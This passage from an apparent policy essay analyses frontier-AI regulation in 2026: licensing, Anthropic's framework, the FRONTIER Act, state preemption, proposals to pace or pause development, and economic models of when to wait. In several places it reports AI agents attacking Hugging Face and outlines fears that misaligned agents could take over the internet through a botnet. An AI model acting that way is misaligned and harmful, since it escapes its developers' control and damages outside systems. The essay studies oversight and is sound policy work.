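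They also proposed a first set of standards. A developer would test each model for dangerous capabilities and for whether people can control it, and have outside experts examine it. The developer would then follow a fixed protocol to decide, based on the results, whether and how to release the model, and would repeat the assessment if new information emerged after release. The options would range from unrestricted release to no release, and they expected release with safeguards to be right in many cases.

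Licensing had powerful supporters, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who recommended it to a Senate committee in May 2023. But in June 2026, a US executive order set up voluntary national security assessments for frontier models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

### Anthropic's proposal

Later in June, Anthropic published the most detailed proposal from a developer. Amodei's essay outlines it, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out the terms.

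| Element | What Anthropic proposes |
| --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models that need more than 10^25 operations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Risks | Biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three |
| Outside tests | Within six months of the law's enactment, developers must regularly engage an independent evaluator, with access to their most capable models and unredacted reports |
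| Publication | A safety framework, a report with each significantly more capable model, and an overall risk report at least every six months |
| Security | Protection of models and training systems against outsiders and insiders, with regular test attacks |
| Incidents | A report to the government within 15 days |
| Power to block | Several options, from fines to a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |

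The compute trigger matches the EU's. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, so it wants an agency to review the criteria every year and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense. The list of risks includes hacking, but a month later Anthropic's own safety policy had no capability threshold for it.

Evaluators would publish their reviews and say whether they agreed with the developer's conclusions. Developers might look for a lenient evaluator, so the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the highest-rated ones in high-stakes cases.

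Anthropic is least definite about the power to block. In one version, an agency could act on any of four findings:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluations
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards

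To prevent abuse, the law could make the agency go to court for any remedy, bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk, and require it to treat equally capable models alike.

This is milder than the essay suggests. Amodei writes that the government should block or reverse a release if the model fails to meet high safety standards. But the framework does not require an evaluator to finish its work before each release. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which could be months old. And if the law adopted the limit on the agency's own judgement, officials who thought a model was dangerous could not act when both the developer and a properly chosen evaluator disagreed. The result would be regular inspection with a power to intervene, rather than a requirement for approval before release.

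Like SB 53, the incident rule counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt, so it could have missed the attack on Hugging Face a month later.

OpenAI published a rival plan eight days before Anthropic's. It would require government evaluation before release, but the evaluation could not block a model and would lapse at a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how anyone would measure risk.

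### The comparison with aircraft, cars and drugs

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if they are badly designed. He would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

In the United States, an aircraft maker needs the FAA to certify a design before airlines can fly it, and a drug company needs approval before it can sell a drug. Carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if a car proves unsafe. Anthropic's framework is closer to the rules for cars than to those for aircraft because it lets releases go ahead unless an agency finds a violation, though it differs from the car rules in using outside evaluators.

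Aircraft certification is a poor guide to testing frontier models. Engineers know most of the ways a wing can fail and can estimate how likely each one is, but nobody can yet do this for a frontier model. Certification also doesn't have to assume that thousands of passengers will spend months looking for a way to crash the plane, whereas a model's safeguards have to withstand users who make a similar effort to get around them.

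Drugs are a better comparison, because regulators approve them on the evidence of trials even when nobody fully understands how they work. However, a trial tests a drug for a particular condition in a defined group of patients. A general-purpose model has no such limits, and testers can try only a small part of what people will do with it. A harmful drug also tends to injure patients one at a time, so doctors have a chance to notice, while a single user of a model might cause a catastrophe.

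Approval could also be too slow. In the same essay, Amodei complains that drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. The best AI models are out of date within months, so even a one-year test would amount to a ban.

The FAA delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months. This supports Anthropic's insistence on independent evaluators. Aviation also shows that an industry can thrive even when companies must prove their products safe before selling them. But AI regulators probably do not yet have tests they can rely on, as regulators of aircraft and drugs do.

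### The federal bills of 2026

Congress has considered several ways to put outside checks on frontier models. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first major proposal of the summer, a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that it would have required independent safety audits and incident reports, protected whistleblowers, and overridden state laws on model development for three years. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

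Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with Trahan among its cosponsors. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties increase with the size of the developer.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over the past three years | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report by the release of each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
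| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it does so |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also engage a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are good enough |

The verifier's job is much harder than the auditor's. An auditor can compare what a company did with what it promised, while a verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the bill contains no method for measuring either. Verifiers can lose their licences if they pass models that turn out to be inadequately protected, but they are immune from nearly all lawsuits over the resulting harm.

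None of these duties makes a release wait for permission. Instead, the bill gives the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to restrict or suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
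2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written findings, and can renew it if the facts still justify it.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

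Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to 10 years.

Officials can raise the bill's compute threshold but cannot lower it, which is a serious flaw in a law meant to last. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, more of those models will fall outside the law each year until Congress amends it.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report on it, based largely on unnamed sources. The draft would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled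 how much power the government would hold or who would run the tests, and they had not published a text.

A duty of care suits a field where nobody can yet write detailed requirements, because what counts as reasonable care can change as the science improves. But a developer may not learn what the duty required until after something goes wrong, so the duty would be less useful without the power to block a release.

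Both efforts lost momentum in the autumn. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, no AI bill had reached the House floor, although 11 had cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of the month, it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked Senator Mark Warner's attempt to advance a separate AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

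### What happens to state laws

All three congressional proposals would preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. Supporters of preemption want to spare companies from following different rules in different states. Opponents point out that the only American laws aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier AI are state laws, and they fear that Congress will replace them with weaker ones.

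The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the June draft's but lasts longer. It covers only disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, praised the narrower wording, according to Capitol Releases. However, the Act drops the draft's three-year limit, so states could not act again on these subjects unless Congress changed the law.

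California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly cover the same three subjects. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", which may or may not include laws already in force. If courts decided that it does, those laws could lapse as soon as the bill became law. The federal duty to publish a safety framework would start a year later, and the verifiers' work could start later still, so a bill meant to strengthen oversight could reduce it at first.

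Anthropic's framework would avoid this by allowing preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's proposals, and only for the functions Congress has expressly taken over. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups went further and asked for a federal minimum that states could add to.

### Whether approval favours incumbents

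Jeremy Howard's argument that licensing concentrates power applies here, and so does John Cochrane's suspicion of companies that ask for regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff helped write the 2023 paper, and a leading developer wrote the most prominent proposal of 2026. A rich company can pay for lawyers and evaluators and withstand a delay of several weeks more easily than a challenger can.

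Supporters reply that the rules would exempt nearly everyone. A start-up that spends $100 million a year on AI research and earns little would fall outside Anthropic's proposal. Under the FRONTIER Act, only companies that have spent at least $10 billion in three years would need a licensed verifier. This largely answers the objection for small firms. It is less convincing for a company about to cross a threshold, which would take on the new costs just as it began to compete with the leaders.

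The exemptions also weaken the protection. Under Anthropic's plan, a small company could release a dangerous model without any outside evaluation. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its emergency power applies to any frontier developer, though the Secretary would have to discover the danger without a verifier's help.

A shortage of evaluators could hurt challengers more than the rules themselves would. Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry does not exist, and the largest developers could book most of the few qualified experts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the evaluations at first, which would help only if it hired enough evaluators.

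### Political use of a blocking power

An official who can stop a release can also punish a company for its politics, or demand favours for allowing it. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this with written findings, time limits and hearings. It would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The protections are weakest in the first 45 days. The Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, can issue a provisional order without a technical assessment. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who cannot veto the order, and during that period courts can lift it only on constitutional grounds. Congress must get a copy within three days, but the Secretary only has to publish final orders. If a frontier model is useful for about six months, as Cochrane estimates, a 45-day suspension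 would take up a quarter of its commercial life, so even an order that would never survive in court could do a company a lot of harm.

The best reply is that the government can already pressure developers, with fewer safeguards. Mills reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that people could bypass the models' safeguards. A law with clear grounds and deadlines would be better than improvised orders like this, but only if it replaced them. The exclusivity clause might not do so, because it covers only actions that rest substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different national security reason could argue that the clause did not apply.

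Anthropic's option of requiring the agency to go to court first would protect companies better but take longer. The framework therefore allows temporary measures in emergencies, which brings back some of the same risk. No design removes this trade-off, because an agency that acts within days must do so before a judge has examined the evidence.

### Dangers before release

A test at release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does from inside the company, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

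The FRONTIER Act partly answers this objection. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Verifiers would have to examine internal use as well as releases, and the Secretary could suspend internal use. The bill also counts any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, so a developer would probably have to report an attack like the one in July within 72 hours.

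But the bill doesn't require a check before internal use begins. Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models, and the September letter to Senate leaders asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Checking every model before internal use would be hard, because developers produce many intermediate versions during training, and an authority that had to approve each one would be involved in their daily research. A government could more easily approve the environment in which a company runs its untested models, much as it inspects laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and then let the company work inside it.

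Anderljung and colleagues had already argued that regulation must cover development as well as release. For future frontier models, they suggested risk assessments before training and a rule against large jumps in capability from one generation to the next. Assessments before training would catch some dangers that a release test misses, but officials would have to predict what a model will be able to do instead of measuring it. A limit on jumps would partly avoid that problem, but it would also restrict how fast developers may advance.

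## The case for slowing development until safeguards catch up

Some people would restrict how fast developers may advance, because they think new capabilities are arriving faster than anyone can learn to control them. Some of them would only slow development (pacing), while others would stop frontier development for a time (a pause). Others would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, with no planned end to the ban.

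In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, says that safe development depends on three things: progress in making new capabilities safe, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. If researchers can neither make a capability safe nor measure its danger, the only option left is to hold development back.

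### From the pause letter to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, but the leading labs did not pause.

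In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei writes that he still thinks a slowdown in 2023 made little sense. He questions what anyone would have done with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

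This is a good argument about alignment research, but the letter's signatories also wanted labs and outside experts to agree on shared safety protocols during the pause. Governments could also have used the time to start building the institutions they would need.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. First, AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

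Others in the industry had asked for this before him. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five principles:

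1. Risk assessments. A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders with roughly the access of employees would check each company's safety practices.
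4. A speed limit. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Pacing the frontier. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The outline is stricter than the framework Anthropic published in June. Under the outline, the government could block training and internal use as well as releases. The June framework accepted preemption of state laws if the federal law was strong enough, but Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

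The speed limit is the newest idea. AI companies have long used models for routine work such as filtering data, and Amodei sees no need to forbid that. But he considers it dangerous for any company to let models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. A waiting period separates the two by stopping each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next. For example, if AI assistance allowed a company to produce a new generation every two months, a 60-day wait could nearly double the interval. The rule would need a careful definition of "significantly" more capable, because otherwise a company could avoid the wait by advancing in many small steps.

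### Anthropic's own steps

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the outline voluntarily. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters against theft. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and will extend the delay if it is still not satisfied in January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

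As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei recommends a far longer wait to legislators. A company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, which explains the difference and is a good argument for making the wait compulsory.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thought this estimate was slightly too low. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland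 points out that Anthropic continued its other research and development. When pretraining starts, the company can use whatever its researchers have discovered in the meantime.

Both descriptions can be right, because Anthropic may lose a lot of money and market share from a six-week delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also leaves out the main benefit Anthropic was seeking, a model that is harder to steal and therefore safer, even if it appears on nearly the same date.

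### Ways to slow down

Anton Leicht, who warned in 2024 against campaigning for early rules, now expects governments to try pacing eventually. But he complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows what that means". If supporters of pacing don't work out a mechanism, he expects policymakers to choose a flawed one.

One proposed method relies on a safety case, a structured argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt development until it satisfies them. Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements under heavy pressure to approve, and might certify dangerous projects. The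 method may also stop development too late, and it doesn't address research secrets stolen before a model exists.

Amodei's proposed blocking power has a similar weakness. Lifland supports it anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

The AI Futures Project's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that it may spend on improving capabilities. In its example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and uses most of the freed compute to serve customers, so it could keep earning money from its existing models. Enforcing the cap would not require anyone to judge whether a particular model was safe.

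| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI accelerates its own development | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement |

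All these figures come from one group, which favours a much longer slowdown, and Lifland stresses that his are medians of wide distributions. The figures also assume good compliance. For instance, the estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the numbers.

Any of these rules would also need a way to check compliance. A company could promise not to use a new model for research, then use it for research anyway on computers nobody was monitoring. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore wants companies to report how they use their compute and outside auditors to verify the reports. He argues that even a waiting period depends on this reporting and auditing.

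### A pause and an international deal

Lifland thinks pacing within the United States can't make the risk very small. He expects safe superintelligence to require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. His plan has three stages:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious.
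2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, does not want to give up its benefits, and believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible. Leicht thinks halting progress and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder.

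Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, replies by comparing AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop, but Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14 days amount to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. The comparison is persuasive if nobody can see the danger coming. Amodei would answer that researchers learn about the danger by studying the newest models, so they can discover some of it only if development continues.

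The disagreement depends mainly on how long alignment will take. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Unless China slows down too, the United States would use up its lead before gaining the time he wants.

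Amodei would deal with this partly by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, because its companies would have weaker models to steal or distil (train their own models on the answers of). Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is its far larger supply of compute, so it has room to give up some speed.

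### China's response

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's first essay within two days. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

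Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised a real difficulty for Amodei's plan by asking what cooperation would look like if the United States restricted China's access to the most advanced chips at the same time. The Cold War offers a partial answer, since Washington and Moscow agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1987 while the West was still restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has pointed to agreements on such missiles as a loose model for slowing or even pausing AI. But it is much harder for inspectors to see what a company is doing inside a data centre than to count missiles.

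President Trump also played down the calls for a slowdown the day after the essay appeared, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Still, Amodei's November essay welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with any of several listed "precursor" traits.

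A law against superintelligence alone would be hard to enforce, because officials might not recognise such a system until someone had built it. Naming precursors in the law lets them act earlier. The drawback, as Reason's title indicates, is that useful products may already have traits that sound like warning signs. Legislators could avoid this by listing only traits that no current system has, but they would then have to guess which of those traits will appear before the danger does.

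In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. This is close to Amodei's view that no company should let AI build its successors unaided. It is hard to decide how much AI help such a ban should allow. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, so a ban on any assistance would stop ordinary work, while a ban only on complete autonomy would allow almost everything that worries supporters of pacing. With a waiting period, officials could at least adjust the length.

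### Who sets the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting AI companies shape their own regulation. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei's proposals would require competitors to adopt practices that Anthropic already has, and Karpf expects the company to revise them when they get in its way. He also thinks that companies will capture outside evaluators unless the government backs those evaluators.

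Amodei answers part of this in the November essay by calling for mandatory testing, a government power to block models, and an agency that could lengthen the waiting period. But Congress has passed none of these measures. Anthropic can end its 14-day wait whenever it likes and has withdrawn a safety commitment before.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also worries about a few companies controlling AI. He wrote in September that AI's gains should be "diffused broadly across countries, communities, and companies" and that both closed and open models should thrive, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. But he also welcomed "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right. His concern applies most to an agreement among the leading developers, which could protect their position as well as the public. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination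 are legally difficult and would need government support.

### Pacing and progress

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), technology writer Venkatesh Rao argues that pacing need not sacrifice progress for safety, as most critics assume it does. His slogan is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Preventing accidents is one way pacing could help progress. If a group of agents did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, governments might shut down far more research than a waiting period would delay, and customers might stop trusting agents altogether. A two-month wait that prevented a two-year shutdown would leave the industry further ahead. This argument holds only if the wait is long enough to prevent the accident, and it gives little support to a slowdown lasting many years.

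The harm from slowing development also depends on how much people can still gain from existing models. In December Nadella said that AI was already capable enough for much office work (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*). If so, businesses could keep benefiting for years while frontier development slowed. Medicine may be different. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures and they require stronger models, a year's delay would lead to many deaths, and the reduction in risk would have to be large enough to justify them.

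## When waiting pays: learning, irreversible harm and the cost of a rule

Each of the six positions weighs the cost of a rule against the harm it might prevent, and each expects people to learn something in the meantime. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s. Their models show which facts would decide between the positions, but can't settle which one is right.

### The value of keeping a choice open

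The central idea comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose the owner of some natural land doesn't yet know how much it is worth if preserved. The owner can preserve it now and still develop it later, but can't undo development. If better information is coming, the freedom to wait for it therefore has a value, called option value (strictly, quasi-option value).

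Suppose that developing the land brings in 60 in each of two periods. Preserving it brings in nothing in the first period and either 200 or nothing in the second, with equal probability. Developing now yields 120, while committing now to preserve the land forever yields 100 on average. But an owner who waits can preserve the land if it proves valuable and develop it if not, which yields 130 on average (half of 200 plus half of 60). The option value is the gain from waiting over the better of the two commitments, which is 10 here. According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, this gain requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and a chance to learn.

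Irreversibility alone is not a reason to hold back. If development brought in 80 a period, developing now would yield 160 and waiting only 140. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) stresses that the original argument only added a cost to weigh against the benefits of irreversible steps, and never ruled them out.

With safety rules, both choices may be hard to undo. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a policy that costs $2 billion and should prevent $2.5 billion of pollution damage. An ordinary cost-benefit test favours adopting it. However, the harm from each ton of pollution will either halve or rise by half within ten years, and if it halves, the policy won't have been worth its cost. Pindyck's answer changes with what can be undone:

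- If the government can't recover any of the cost, waiting ten years is better by $87 million.
- If it can recover 90% of the cost by reversing the policy, acting now is better by $98 million.
- If it can't recover the cost but the pollution disappears half as fast, acting now is better by $162 million.

Option value supports waiting when a rule is hard to repeal, and acting when harm is hard to undo. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) applies it to cases where failing to act is the irreversible step. If a government controls pollution and later finds the lake was safe, it can lift the controls, but it can't bring back a lake it has let die. Permitting an open-weight release is irreversible in the same way.

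Politics can also make a law hard to undo. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, counts political inflexibility and sunk costs together as a reason for weaker environmental policy, and notes that they often have a larger effect than irreversible damage. That may not hold for AI if the possible damage is catastrophic.

### If time alone brings the evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use this reasoning to ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology like generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. The damage is greater when the technology is more capable.

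If the two technologies suit a sector equally well, it should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − G)]

- N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, which grow at rates G and g.
- μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming.
- λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming.
- η is the probability that the sector can't switch back.
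- δ is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N.
- ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

The left side is what the sector gains from a year's use. The right side is the expected loss, in both output and damage, from being stuck with the new technology if a disaster occurs.

In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average (so λ is 0.05), and η is one half. The discount rate is 4%, and the old and new technologies start at the same level and grow at 2% and 2.6% a year. For a sector with damages of twice its output, the right side starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × (50 + 71.4), or about 61% of a year's output, while the gain is zero. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, and the new technology's lead grows. After about 29 years μ has fallen to 5.5%, and the sector should switch. Sectors with smaller damages switch earlier,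 and the whole economy takes about 40 years to switch.

If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly in this case because its damages grow with its abilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. The result holds only for sectors where the damages would exceed the output.

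Unregulated companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman see this as support for the EU AI Act's high-risk categories.

The figure of 40 years is not a forecast. The initial risk, for instance, is simply double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. The result also depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's simplifying assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however little it uses the technology.

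### If learning requires use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changes that assumption. In the model of Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a government chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period equals the level of use, x, which runs from 0 to 1. If no harm appears, the government lowers its estimate of the risk from μ to

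μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

If the estimated risk starts at 20%, it falls to about 11% with half use and no sign of harm. With no use, it stays at 20% however long the government waits.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, damage of 4. A government that expected to learn nothing would allow it only if the risk were below 25%. But if full use reveals the truth and the government can then withdraw AI, the expected result over both periods is (1 − 4μ) + (1 − μ), or 2 − 5μ, ignoring discounting. This is positive for any risk below 40%, so the government should accept an expected loss in the first period for the sake of what it learns. (The draft's general formula for this limit contains a sign error, so these figures follow its payoff equation.)

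Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman. The table shows how early adoption should differ between a government that expects to learn and one that expects to learn nothing. An optimistic government is one that already expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How evidence arrives | People can stop using AI | People can't stop using AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
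| Through use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| With time, whatever the use | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The two papers therefore disagree mainly about where evidence comes from, and partly about whether people can stop using AI. Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction in 1985 and called it an empirical question. They also asked how much development is needed to get the information, since a small amount may be enough.

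Whether people can learn about an AI harm before release depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as effects that are hard to assess without real use. Researchers can use controlled trials to study whether AI helps people make biological weapons, though only with proxy tasks. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a mixed case, because people learned about the danger by running agents, but did so inside a company and before any release.

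Gans's argument is weakest for catastrophes. It assumes that society can survive the first period's damage and then use what it learned, which is reasonable for harm to schools but not for an engineered pandemic. His practical advice is more cautious than rapid adoption. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) proposes small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage, which is close to the reasoning behind staged release.

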